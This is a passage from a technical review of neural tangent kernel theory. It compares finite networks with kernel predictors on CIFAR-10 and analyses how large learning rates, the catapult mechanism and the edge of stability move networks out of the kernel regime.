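The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Lee and colleagues used 45,000 for training, 5,000 for choosing settings and 10,000 for testing. They compared three ReLU architectures. The fully connected network, FCN, had three layers of width 2,048. The two convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels and differed only in how they turned the last feature map into class scores. CNN-VEC flattens the map into a vector, so its last layer has separate weights for each position in the image. CNN-GAP first averages each channel over all positions (global average pooling), so shifting the image barely changes its output.

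For each architecture, a base network was trained under conditions close to those of the limit theorems, with a squared loss, no penalty on the weights and a constant learning rate no higher than an estimate of the critical learning rate. Training ran long enough for the network to correctly classify more than 99% of a sample of its training images. The only compromise made to save computation was to use small batches of 40 or 100 images, after a check that much larger batches gave similar training curves.

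Lee and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, or a few in combination. Averaging many networks brings the finite model closer to the kernel predictor, for example, while a large learning rate or an L2 penalty breaks the correspondence. They ran the networks in both parameterisations, and also trained linearised networks. For the kernels they solved the regression exactly on the full training set. These are the test accuracies in percent, with the standard parameterisation before the slash and the NTK parameterisation after it:

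| Model | FCN | CNN-VEC | CNN-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 47.8 / 46.2 | 56.7 / 60.7 | 80.3 / 80.6 |
| Centred network | 53.2 / 51.7 | 60.8 / 58.1 | 81.3 / 81.7 |
| Ensemble of 64 | 58.1 / 58.1 | 67.3 / 71.3 | 84.2 / 85.2 |
| Centred ensemble of 64 | 58.3 / 58.3 | 65.7 / 67.2 | 84.6 / 85.8 |
| Linearised network | 43.1 / 48.6 | 52.4 / 55.9 | about 70, training incomplete |
| Centred linearised network | 51.5 / 52.1 | 60.6 / 58.9 | – |
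| Linearised ensemble of 64 | 57.9 / 58.0 | 64.6 / 65.5 | – |
| Kernel predictor (NTK) | 58.1 / 58.3 | 66.6 / 66.8 | 77.0 / 77.0 |
| NNGP | 58.6 | 66.7 | 78.0 |

The kernel predictor beat the base FCN by at least ten points and the base CNN-VEC by six to ten, but lost to the base CNN-GAP by more than three. Tuning the learning rate, L2 penalty and stopping time raised a single FCN to at most 55.9%, still below its kernel. A single CNN-VEC beat its kernel in both parameterisations, but only with both L2 regularisation and early stopping.

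### The part played by initialisation variance

Ensembles make it possible to estimate how much of a single network's error is initialisation variance. Let E₁ be the squared test error of one network and E₆₄ that of an ensemble of 64. Since E₁ = bias + variance and E₆₄ = bias + variance/64, the variance is (64/63)(E₁ − E₆₄). The squared errors that Lee and colleagues report for the standard parameterisation lead to these values:

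| Squared test error | FCN | CNN-VEC | CNN-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base network | 0.0443 | 0.0381 | 0.0209 |
| Ensemble of 64 | 0.0301 | 0.0278 | 0.0172 |
| Estimated variance | 0.0144 | 0.0105 | 0.0038 |
| Estimated bias | 0.0299 | 0.0276 | 0.0171 |
| Kernel predictor | 0.0306 | 0.0287 | 0.0233 |

The estimates are approximate, because the base network and the ensemble members may have used slightly different learning rates. For FCN, they still leave little doubt that a single network does worse than the kernel predictor because trained networks vary around their average. This variance makes up a third of the single network's error, and the remaining bias is about the same as the kernel predictor's error. Averaging the networks therefore raises accuracy from 47.8% to 58.1%, which closes the gap almost exactly.

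A linearised network's kernel stays fixed during training, so the scatter between random initialisations comes only from the initial output f₀ and the empirical NTK. In the standard parameterisation, centring, which removes the initial output, cut the squared error of a linearised FCN from 0.0524 to 0.0371. Averaging 64 centred networks cut it further to 0.0305, about the same as the kernel predictor's 0.0306. About 70% of the excess error over the kernel predictor therefore came from the random initial output. The rest came from the random kernel, which still raised the error noticeably at width 2,048.

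Centring also improved the ordinary FCN by five to six points, but this evidence is less clear because the search for the best centred network included learning rates up to 16 times the critical value. Making a network behave more like its kernel helps only where the kernel is the better model. In CNN-VEC with the NTK parameterisation, where the kernel was less accurate, centring lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 71.3% to 67.2%, close to the kernel predictor's 66.8%.

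### The part played by the moving kernel

An ensemble of ordinary networks and an ensemble of linearised networks start from the same distribution of random kernels, and averaging removes nearly all the initialisation variance from both. At small learning rates, any difference between them therefore comes mainly from the kernel changing during training. For FCN, this change made almost no difference to accuracy in the standard parameterisation, where the two ensembles reached 58.1% and 57.9%. For CNN-VEC, the ordinary ensemble was ahead by 2.7 points in the standard parameterisation and by 5.9 in the NTK parameterisation. The changing kernel improved CNN-VEC's average prediction, but the variance of a single network was large enough to hide the benefit.

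CNN-GAP has the smallest variance of the three, and its estimated bias is about a quarter lower than the kernel predictor's error. A single network therefore beats the kernel, and an ensemble widens the lead to more than seven points by removing the remaining variance. Lee and colleagues point out that CNN-GAP also has a comparatively small variance after training in the infinite-width theory, which is consistent with the modest effect of centring.

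The causes could not be separated in the same way for CNN-GAP because its linearised version trained too slowly. After more than 10 million steps, its best training accuracy was still below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%. Pooling increases the spread of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues by a factor equal to the number of pixels (1,024 for CIFAR-10), so patterns with small eigenvalues take about a thousand times longer to learn. The ordinary CNN-GAP did fit its training data at a small learning rate, which suggests that its kernel changed substantially during training.

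### Training all layers or only the last

In the basic comparison, the NNGP kernel beat the NTK by 0.3 to 0.6 points for FCN and by about one point for CNN-GAP, and the two were level for CNN-VEC. One might expect the NTK to predict better, because it accounts for the training of every layer, while the NNGP describes a network in which gradient descent trains only the last. Lee and colleagues found the same tendency on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), but the NNGP's advantage was less consistent on small tables of non-image data. The NNGP also needs about half as much memory and computation as the NTK.

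Moving from the NNGP to the NTK adds the gradients of the earlier layers to the kernel, but it does not let those layers adapt to the labels. The comparison provides no evidence that fixed gradient features help by themselves on these images, which agrees with the nearly equal errors Liu and colleagues found for the two kinds of kernel.

### Making the comparison fair to the kernels

Kernel accuracy depends heavily on the ridge, the numerical precision and the preprocessing of the images. Lee and colleagues tuned the ridge separately for each kernel. They added ε times the average diagonal entry of the kernel matrix to each diagonal entry, and tried ε = 0 and 14 values between 10⁻⁷ and 100.

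A ridge has much the same effect as early stopping. For an error pattern with eigenvalue λ, a ridge of size ρ fits the fraction λ/(λ + ρ), while gradient flow up to time t fits 1 − e^(−λt). Both fractions are near one for large eigenvalues and near zero for small ones, so a ridge of about 1/t resembles stopping at time t. Lee and colleagues confirmed this correspondence on kernels trained with up to 2,560 images. The tuned ridge thus gave the kernels protection against overfitting that the base networks lacked. This protection cannot explain the whole FCN gap, because an ensemble with no penalty and no early stopping also closed the gap.

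Numerical precision matters because small eigenvalues of K amplify rounding errors just as they amplify the errors from finite width. Lee and colleagues modelled rounding as a random symmetric matrix added to K. If the rounding error in each entry is about σ and there are N training images, the lowest eigenvalue of this noise is about −√(2N) σ. They also found that the i-th eigenvalue of K falls roughly as C N i^(−α), which makes the smallest one C N^(1−α). Setting the two magnitudes equal gives a critical dataset size,

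N* = (C/(√2 σ))^(2/(2α−1)) for α > ½,

beyond which rounding noise swamps the smallest eigenvalues. With α at or below ½ there is no such limit.

The eigenvalues of the CNN-GAP kernel fall quickly, and its critical size is about 10,000 images in 32-bit arithmetic, fewer than CIFAR-10 contains, and about 10 billion in 64-bit arithmetic. The FCN and CNN-VEC kernels do not have this problem at the size of CIFAR-10. At 50,000 images, the 32-bit noise reaches about 4 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same as the ridge of 5 × 10⁻⁵ used in the 2019 work on exact convolutional kernels. Such a ridge keeps the inversion stable, but it also suppresses any useful information the small eigenvalues hold.

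Computing the exact kernel was slow with pooling, because the kernel between two images then depends on the covariance between every pixel of one and every pixel of the other. For 60,000 images of 1,024 pixels, Lee and colleagues had to evaluate a matrix with about 6 × 10⁷ rows and as many columns, which typically took 1,200 GPU hours.

The preprocessing step with the largest effect was ZCA whitening, which reduces the correlations between pixels. If the covariance matrix of the pixels is UDUᵀ, with the variances in the diagonal matrix D, the method multiplies each image by

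U (D + δI)^(−1/2) Uᵀ.

Setting δ = 0 gives every direction in pixel space the same variance, which lowered the accuracy of both kernels and networks. A tuned positive δ only partly evens out the variances, and it raised the NTK predictor's accuracy from 58.1% to 59.7% for FCN, from 66.6% to 69.7% for CNN-VEC and from 77.0% to 83.2% for CNN-GAP.

The same preprocessing raised a single CNN-GAP's accuracy from 80.3% to 84.9%, but the kernel gained more, so the network's lead shrank from 3.3 points to 1.7. In the NTK parameterisation, the lead shrank to half a point. Much of the finite network's apparent advantage therefore came from the kernel's greater sensitivity to input scaling. But whitening lowered the base FCN's accuracy from 47.8% to 44.3%.

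Finite networks outperformed the kernels when the training set was augmented with shifted and mirrored copies of its images. The computation needed to solve a kernel regression directly grows with the cube of the number of examples, so Lee and colleagues fitted separate predictors to differently augmented versions of the training set and averaged up to 50 of them. With whitening as well, the better of the two kernels reached 62.4% for FCN, 73.2% for CNN-VEC and 84.8% for CNN-GAP. Single networks with augmentation and tuned training reached at least 67.4%, 83.0% and 86.5%, so the FCN kernel's advantage does not extend to augmented data. The kernels were at some disadvantage because the averaging ignores all similarities between images in different versions of the training set.

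### Limits of the 2020 results

Lee and colleagues tested the full set of interventions on one dataset and at one depth for each type of network. One reviewer asked whether the FCN result would persist in deeper networks, and whether the tasks were too easy for learned representations to help. Another questioned the choice of eight-layer networks when a ResNet-50, a much deeper network with residual connections, reaches about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The study did not include residual connections, normalisation layers or attention, which were all already common. Lee and colleagues themselves cited evidence that wide residual networks do not behave as the infinite-width theory predicts.

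Squared loss, which the closed-form solution requires, also lowered the networks' accuracy. Switching to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, raised the base FCN from 47.8% to 55.0%, CNN-VEC from 56.7% to 64.3% and CNN-GAP from 80.3% to 83.7%. When training was also tuned, a single FCN in the NTK parameterisation reached 59.0%, slightly above the 58.3% of its kernel predictor without whitening. The FCN's ten-point deficit therefore applies to networks trained with squared loss, small learning rates and almost no regularisation, the conditions under which the theory applies.

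### How error falls with more data

A comparison at one dataset size can also mislead because the order of two models may reverse as the data grow. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared the rates at which the errors fall. For N training examples they fitted the test error with

error(N) = A (1/N + a)^β,

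where A, a and β are constants. The constant a allows for a lowest error that a given model can reach. The exponent β measures how efficiently the model uses additional data before it gets there.

Vyas and colleagues' main task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. Their network was the Myrtle CNN, a deep convolutional network with average pooling, 64 channels in its first layers and more in later ones. They used the NTK parameterisation, squared loss and learning rates at which the linearised models also converge. They trained the network, its empirical NTK at initialisation and its infinite-width NTK with the same optimiser and settings, and stopped each at its best test error. With these choices, all three models would agree at infinite width.

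The exponents were 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width NTK and 0.185 for the empirical NTK. Where the constant a is negligible, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the empirical one. On a second task, deciding whether the house number in a photograph is odd or even, the exponents were 0.28, 0.22 and 0.19 in the same order. The network was ahead on this task even with few examples, whereas the kernel did better on small datasets of dogs and horses. These results are for single networks, which beat the kernels despite their initialisation variance.

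The network's exponent stayed above the infinite-width kernel's under most changes to the training procedure. It was 0.294 with full-batch gradient descent, 0.310 without momentum and 0.292 without early stopping, compared with 0.213 to 0.219 for the kernel. It was 0.276 for a network with 16 channels in its first layers and 0.279 for one with 1,024. Starting from an output of exactly zero made almost no difference, and running the network in 64-bit arithmetic instead of its usual lower precision reduced its error only slightly.

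The learning rate mattered more. Tripling it raised the exponent to 0.333, while dividing it by 10 lowered the exponent to 0.262. Dividing it by 1,000 lowered the exponent to 0.204, slightly below that of the infinite-width kernel, but Vyas and colleagues could not tell whether training at this rate had reached the gradient flow limit. In a synthetic task where they could reach that limit, the network still beat both kernels, though a higher learning rate improved it further. Much of the network's advantage in data scaling on natural-looking images may therefore come from using a larger learning rate, even one below the critical value.

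Vyas and colleagues found that, with the number of training examples fixed, the empirical NTK's error fell steadily with width towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The network's error first fell below the infinite-width kernel's, then rose back towards it. This happened with 4,000 dog and horse images at up to 1,024 channels, and more strongly with 1,000 house-number images at up to 4,096. If a finite network beats its kernel and the limit theorem holds, the network's error must eventually rise as width increases, although the rise may start at widths far too large for practical use.

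They also tested whether the advantage comes from the kernel adapting to the data. They extracted the empirical NTK at the end of training and used it as a fixed kernel on the same examples, where it performed almost as well as the network. The kernel extracted after training on 16,000 or 64,000 examples was better than the initial one, but when they held it fixed and varied the number of examples, its exponent was only about 0.1. The network's curve is therefore steeper because its kernel keeps improving as the training set grows.

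The kernel also improved through most of training. For about the first 140 batches, or half a pass through 64,000 examples, it hardly changed and the network behaved like its linearisation. After that, the kernel's test error fell steadily, roughly as a power law in training time. Expanding the network to second order in the weights, which lets the kernel change in a simple way, did not match the network's scaling. Leading-order corrections to the kernel may therefore miss an important part of what happens at practical widths and dataset sizes.

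### Larger kernels and newer comparisons

Kernels also improve greatly with more data. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) spread the computation over many machines and used up to five million images from CIFAR-5m. The error followed a power law over four to five orders of magnitude in dataset size. The exponent was lowest for a fully connected kernel, higher for a convolutional one without pooling, and highest for a Myrtle kernel with pooling. Architecture affects how efficiently a model uses data even when its features are fixed.

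Adlam and colleagues expanded CIFAR-10 twentyfold with augmented copies and reached 91.2% test accuracy, a record for a pure kernel method at the time. They fit a single regression to the enlarged dataset, whereas the 2020 work averaged separate predictors. In a test on 1.6 million images, several approximations that needed less computation were clearly less accurate than the full regression. Kernels may therefore have trailed networks on augmented data in 2020 partly because of limited computation. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with larger images, the best kernel reached 44.7%. The study did not train matching finite networks, so it does not settle whether networks use the same data better.

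*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks of width 64 to 512 with their infinite-width kernel on a regression problem on a sphere. Wider networks had predictions and test errors closer to the kernel's throughout training. This supports the limit theorem in a controlled problem but gives little information about natural images.

Other recent authors take it as established that finite networks can do much better than their kernels. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) is about neural fields, which are networks that represent a signal, such as an image, as a function of position. It attributes the sometimes poor performance of infinite-width kernels to their fixed features. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review from November, treats the inability to learn features as the main limitation of NTK theory. This explanation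 fits Vyas and colleagues' results, but the 2020 FCN results show that letting the kernel change does not always improve predictions.

The theory of Bayesian neural networks offers a possible reason for the difference between architectures. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximate theory for networks whose width is comparable to the number of training examples. Earlier work had found that in a fully connected network with one hidden layer and one output, finite width merely multiplies the NNGP kernel by a number that depends on the data. Without a ridge, this number cancels in the average prediction, k(x, X) K⁻¹ y, so finite width can change the variance but not the average. For deeper fully connected networks, the approximate theory needs at most one such number per hidden layer.

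In convolutional networks, the finite-width correction acts locally and depends on the data, so it can also change the relative importance of different parts of the image. This would explain why averaging raised the FCN's performance to that of its kernel, while the convolutional ensembles outperformed theirs. The comparison is imperfect because Baglioni and colleagues studied samples from a Bayesian posterior, with about a thousand training examples, while Lee and colleagues trained their networks by gradient descent.

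## What does a large learning rate change?

The limit theorems exclude learning rates at which the linearised network diverges, but finite networks often train well at such rates.

### The critical learning rate

Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, so in a linearised network the vector r of training errors follows

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηK) rₜ,

where K is the kernel matrix and η the learning rate. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of K by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. That part of the error shrinks when ηλ lies between 0 and 2. Above 2, every step overshoots the target by more than the last one did. All parts of the error shrink only if the largest eigenvalue meets the condition, so the critical learning rate is

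η_crit = 2/λmax.

If the loss averages over the training examples instead of adding them up, the formula holds with K divided by their number.

A single large eigenvalue therefore limits how fast the network can learn along the other eigenvectors. On the handwritten digits that Jacot and colleagues used, the error along the second eigenvector shrinks by only 5% per step, even at the critical learning rate.

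### The catapult mechanism

In the toy network f = (u · v)/√n, the kernel is a single number Θ with mean 2, so the critical rate is about 1. Suppose the target is 0. One step of gradient descent replaces u by u − ηfv/√n and v by v − ηfu/√n. Multiplying out gives two equations that are exact at every width:

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ (1 − ηΘₜ + η²fₜ²/n)

Θₜ₊₁ = Θₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηΘₜ − 4).

Without the terms in 1/n, the kernel stays constant and the output follows the linearised network. Lewkowycz and colleagues showed that these terms can rescue training when the learning rate is above its critical value. Take n = 100, with an initial kernel of 2, an initial output of 1 and a learning rate of 1.5:

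| Step | Output f | Kernel Θ | Output of the linearised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.98 | 1.99 | −2 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 1.93 | 4 |
| 3 | −5.88 | 1.69 | −8 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 0.93 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.16 | −32 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 64 |

At first ηΘ is 3, so each step roughly doubles the output and flips its sign. The kernel barely changes while f²/n is small. By step 3 the output's magnitude has grown to 5.9 and f²/n is 0.35, large enough that the next step cuts the kernel from 1.69 to 0.93. The new value is below 2/η = 1.33, the largest kernel at which this learning rate is stable. From step 5 onwards the output shrinks by about 23% per step, and training converges. The linearised network's kernel stays at 2, so its output keeps doubling in magnitude at each step.

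Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult mechanism, because the loss first shoots up and then settles in a region where it curves less steeply. In the table, the output starts to shrink at step 4, even though the kernel is still above 1.33 at the start of that step, because the term η²f²/n offsets part of the overshoot. That term becomes negligible once the output is small, so training converges only if the kernel ends up below 2/η.

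The kernel falls because of the finite step size. Under gradient flow, Θ² − 4f²/n stays constant, whereas a step of gradient descent multiplies it by (1 − η²f²/n)². In the step from 3 to 4, this factor is about 0.05. The catapult shrinks the part of u perpendicular to v and the part of v perpendicular to u. These parts add to the kernel but not to the output.

The kernel Θ falls only while ηΘ is below 4, where η is the learning rate. Above 4, the kernel and the output grow together. If Θ₀ is the initial kernel, the toy network can therefore train at rates up to 4/Θ₀, which is twice the critical rate.

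### Why a wide network is not immune

The kernel changes by an amount of order one when f²/n is of order one, so the output f must first grow to about √n. Above the critical learning rate the output grows exponentially, so the number of steps needed is only logarithmic in the width n. If the output doubles at each step, it reaches √n after about 3 steps at width 100 and about 10 at width 1,000,000. The wider network's kernel changes much less per step at first, but it takes only about 7 more steps to change by an amount of order one.

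This does not contradict the limit theorems, which fix the number of training steps before the width goes to infinity. After any fixed number of steps, f²/n still tends to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues let the number of steps grow with the logarithm of the width, and the catapult then still occurs at infinite width. An expansion of the network's output in powers of 1/n cannot describe the catapult, because the leading term diverges and all the later terms become equally large.

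With several training examples, the errors grow fastest along the top eigenvector of the kernel matrix, and its eigenvalue falls below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The kernel then stops changing and the network again behaves like a linear model, but with a different kernel from the one it started with. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 512 MNIST digits. A linearisation taken at step 10, after the catapult, matched the network's accuracy at learning rates up to about 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the top eigenvalue at the start.

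### How far deep networks follow the toy model

The same thresholds appear in deeper, nonlinear networks. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of width 2,048 and in a wide residual network, Lewkowycz and colleagues found that the top eigenvalue stayed nearly constant early in training at learning rates below 2/λ₀. Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the eigenvalue fell below 2/η, and the loss stopped rising within ten steps. ReLU networks continued to train up to about 12/λ₀, while the limit for tanh networks was close to the toy model's 4/λ₀. They did not derive the higher ReLU limit, but suggested that ReLU may reduce the curvature in a separate way.

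These experiments used wide networks. *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2023) varied width and depth and found that narrow, deep networks can be trained at larger learning rates without an initial rise in the loss. The paper measured the learning rate in units of 1/λ₀, where λ₀ is now the initial sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. For squared loss, the sharpness is close to the kernel's largest eigenvalue when the training errors are small.

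In a convolutional network with 5 layers of 512 channels, the loss rose at learning rates above 2.8/λ₀, and training diverged above 17/λ₀. With 10 layers of 128 channels, the loss did not rise until the learning rate reached 37/λ₀, and training diverged above 48/λ₀. In such networks, the sharpness can fall a long way while the loss also falls. As the width increased, the lowest learning rate that made the loss rise dropped towards 2/λ₀.

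The toy network shows this effect weakly. With an output of 1 and a kernel of 2, the loss rises on the first step only if 2η exceeds 2 + η²/n. The threshold learning rate is therefore about 1.17 at width 4, compared with 1 at infinite width. Kalra and Barkeshli found much larger shifts in deep networks, and large variation between random starts. They limited their conclusions to networks whose depth is small relative to their width. For fully connected networks, this meant a depth of at most about one sixteenth of the width. Above that ratio, random fluctuations dominated.

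### Small batches make the catapult a matter of chance

Most networks train on small random batches, and each batch has its own critical rate. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed the toy network trained on one randomly chosen example at a time. The inputs sᵢ have probabilities pᵢ and all targets are 0. While the kernel is nearly constant, a step on input sᵢ multiplies the output by 1 − ηΘsᵢ². Whether the output tends to grow depends on the average logarithm of these factors,

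G = Σᵢ pᵢ log |1 − ηΘsᵢ²|.

Their results apply when ηΘs² is between 2 and 4 for the largest input. If G is positive, the output almost certainly grows until it reduces the kernel. If G is negative, the output usually shrinks, but an unlucky run of examples can still cause a catapult.

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0.5 with equal probability, and ηΘ = 3. The factors have sizes 2 and 0.25, so G is negative. Full-batch gradient descent would multiply the output by 1 − 3 × 0.625 = −0.875 at each step and converge without a spike. When each step uses a single example, the probability of a large spike falls roughly as n^(−0.35), according to Gess and Heydecker's formula. Increasing the width n from 100 to 1,000,000 therefore makes a large spike about 25 times less likely.

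In this regime, width protects the kernel, but the protection grows slowly as width increases. In another example, Gess and Heydecker found a probability of about 0.25 even when n/η was around 10¹². They also proved that a substantial fall in the kernel without a large spike is exponentially unlikely. Their theorems cover the toy network and, for a special initialisation, a ReLU version of it, both with one-dimensional inputs.

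### Does a large rate improve accuracy?

Lewkowycz and colleagues expected the best accuracy above the critical learning rate, because earlier work had found that flatter minima, where the loss curves less, tend to generalise better. A linearised network trained with squared loss cannot benefit in this way, because all its minima have the same curvature.

Their results partly support the idea. The ReLU network trained on 512 digits was most accurate at a learning rate near 12/λ₀. A convolutional network and a wide residual network, both trained on CIFAR-10 for a fixed number of steps, also did best at rates above the critical rate and close to the largest usable one. But a fixed number of steps favours large rates, because a network with a tiny learning rate barely moves from its starting point.

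They therefore repeated the comparison, holding the product of learning rate and number of steps constant. The convolutional network's accuracy was then flat up to the largest usable rate and showed no correlation with curvature. The residual network still did best above the critical rate when all runs ended with the same small learning rate, which equalised the noise from random batches. Each comparison used a single random initialisation, so small differences are weak evidence.

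The 2020 study of Lee and colleagues allows a comparison with the kernel predictor. They estimated the critical rate from the empirical NTK on 16 training images and tried rates from a quarter of that value to 32 times it. Allowing rates above the critical value changed the accuracy of their base networks by about these amounts, in percentage points:

| Network | Standard parameterisation | NTK parameterisation |
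|---|---|---|
| FCN | +1 | +2 |
| CNN-VEC | +5 | little change |
| CNN-GAP | +1 | +2 |

With a large learning rate alone, a single FCN still performs far worse than its kernel. CNN-VEC's larger gain in the standard parameterisation is enough to match the same architecture trained at a small rate in the NTK parameterisation, but not to match its kernel. Lee and colleagues also found that combining a large rate with L2 regularisation often improves performance by more than the sum of their separate gains.

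They did not explain why the parameterisation matters so much for CNN-VEC. In the toy network with the standard parameterisation, the output weights contribute n of the kernel's mean value of n + 1. A learning rate near the critical value therefore barely trains the hidden layer, and a larger one might help by changing its weights more. But this should also help the FCN, which gained only about one point.

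### The edge of stability

The critical rate discussed so far depends on the kernel at the start of training. In finite networks the kernel's top eigenvalue often rises later, so a learning rate that was safe at first can become too large. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that, under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tends to keep rising until it reaches 2/η. They call this process progressive sharpening.

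At that point, gradient descent on a quadratic loss with the same curvature would diverge. The network's weights do begin to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, and the loss may spike. But the sharpness then stays at or just above 2/η, while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they reduced the learning rate partway through training, the sharpness immediately began rising towards the higher threshold.

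When a VGG network, a deep convolutional architecture, was trained on CIFAR-10 with very small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so the largest stable learning rate fell from about 0.3 to 0.0009. Cohen and colleagues found that standard networks on CIFAR-10 reach the edge of stability at any reasonable learning rate. A learning rate that is small relative to the initial kernel therefore does not ensure that a finite network stays in the kernel regime.

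#### The effect of width

Progressive sharpening must vanish in the NTK limit, where the kernel is constant. Cohen and colleagues did observe less of it in wider networks, in both the standard and the NTK parameterisation. They also observed less in shallower networks and on easier tasks. However, Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, point out that the width trend came from experiments with cross-entropy loss. Their own experiments with tanh networks suggested that the trend may not hold for squared loss at the widths they tried. Their list of key factors includes depth and the number of training examples, both of which increase sharpening, but leaves out width.

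The parameterisation also affects how sharpness depends on width. According to *Feature Learning Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025), earlier work found that sharpness depends heavily on width in the kernel regime but hardly at all when networks learn features. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, derived a similar contrast for deep networks without nonlinearities. The growth of the kernel's top eigenvalue towards the edge of stability varied strongly with width in the NTK parameterisation, but was nearly the same at all widths under the maximal-update parameterisation, which scales initial weights and learning rates so that networks still learn features at infinite width.

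#### Whether the kernel improves

A smaller top eigenvalue makes training stable but does not by itself improve the kernel's predictions. Multiplying the whole kernel by a constant leaves the kernel predictor unchanged, so better predictions require a change in the eigenvectors or in the relative sizes of the eigenvalues.

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found such a change at the edge of stability. They measured how well the kernel matrix K matches the vector y of training targets with the alignment

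yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The alignment is high when the targets lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. It does not change if the whole kernel is multiplied by a constant.

Their main experiments used about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. They trained a four-layer fully connected network and a small vision transformer, which is based on attention. For each architecture, they used the same initial weights at several learning rates and stopped at roughly the same training loss. Larger rates produced higher final alignment in both architectures. In the fully connected network, alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step while sharpness was falling, and changed by an average of between −0.0014 and 0.0003 per step while sharpness was rising.

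Jiang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified two-layer linear network, that the fall in sharpness contributes to the alignment. They observed lower test loss after the oscillation, and a known bound on the test error improves when the targets align with the leading eigenvectors. The alignment is more direct evidence of feature learning than the fall in sharpness, though it comes from small datasets.

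Whether flat minima generalise better remains disputed. According to *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026), gradient methods avoid sharp minima because these are unstable, which does not show that flat minima generalise better. Earlier work had also shown that minima that generalise well can be arbitrarily sharp. As its title indicates, the paper also concerns how large learning rates worsen performance on inputs longer than those seen in training.

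### Why large rates remain usable in the standard parameterisation

In the standard parameterisation, the critical learning rate falls as 1/n, and at rates that small the hidden layers of very wide networks would stop learning features. In practice, the best learning rate often falls only as about 1/√n. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) investigates why these larger rates do not make training diverge.

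The catapult mechanism is an obvious candidate, but it is not enough. In the standard parameterisation, the toy network is f = u · v, and its equations become

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ (1 − ηΘₜ + η²fₜ²)

Θₜ₊₁ = Θₜ + ηfₜ²(ηΘₜ − 4),

with an initial kernel of about n. The critical rate is about 2/n, and the kernel can fall only at rates below about 4/n. The catapult thus doubles the usable rate at every width but leaves the 1/n law in place. Haas and colleagues confirmed this scaling in simulations.

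They also tested another proposed explanation. The 1/n law assumes that the changes in a layer's weights line up with the layer's inputs, so that their effects add up instead of partly cancelling. If this alignment weakened with width over a long training run, larger learning rates would be safe. In transformers, the alignment weakened during training, but it depended little on width even after about 2,000 batches.

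#### The loss function

Haas and colleagues support an explanation based on the loss function. With squared loss, the error signal sent back through the network is the output minus the target, f − y, so an output that is too large causes an even larger update. Cross-entropy loss first converts the outputs into probabilities. The error signal is then the difference between these probabilities and the correct labels, and none of its entries can exceed 1 in size. The raw outputs can therefore become very large without making the next update explode.

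Counting powers of n shows which rates this permits. The last hidden layer has n activations of order one, and a step changes each output weight by an amount of order η. The effects add up across the n units, so the output changes by about ηn. In the hidden layers after the first, the backward signal is smaller by a factor of √n because it passes through output weights of size 1/√n, and the activations therefore change by about η√n. For plain stochastic gradient descent on networks with at least two hidden layers, this gives:

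| Learning rate proportional to | Change in output | Change in later hidden layers | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | order 1 | order 1/√n | stable | stable |
| 1/√n | order √n | order 1 | diverges | stable |
| constant | order n | order √n | diverges | diverges |

Haas and colleagues use the term "controlled divergence" for learning rates that scale between 1/n and 1/√n, including 1/√n. In this range, the outputs grow without limit as the width increases, but the gradients and hidden activations do not. At a rate proportional to 1/√n, every hidden layer after the first still learns features at infinite width. The first hidden layer does not, because it receives a fixed number of inputs and its activations change by only about η/√n. A very wide network in the standard parameterisation therefore need not approach the NTK predictor if it trains with cross-entropy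 and a learning rate that falls slowly enough as width increases.

#### Tests on trained networks

Haas and colleagues tested these predictions on fully connected networks up to width 16,384 and on GPT-style language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With stochastic gradient descent and cross-entropy, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly as 1/√n in both deep fully connected networks and language models. With squared loss, it fell roughly as 1/n in the fully connected networks. The best rate was often close to the largest stable one. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, follows different scaling laws.

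They also compared the two losses on eight-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The difference in training accuracy was larger in the standard parameterisation than in the maximal-update parameterisation, where networks learn features at every width under either loss. This supports the view that cross-entropy helps partly because it permits larger learning rates. The theory predicts only which rates remain stable as the width grows, so it does not determine the best rate in general.

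## What does L2 regularisation change?

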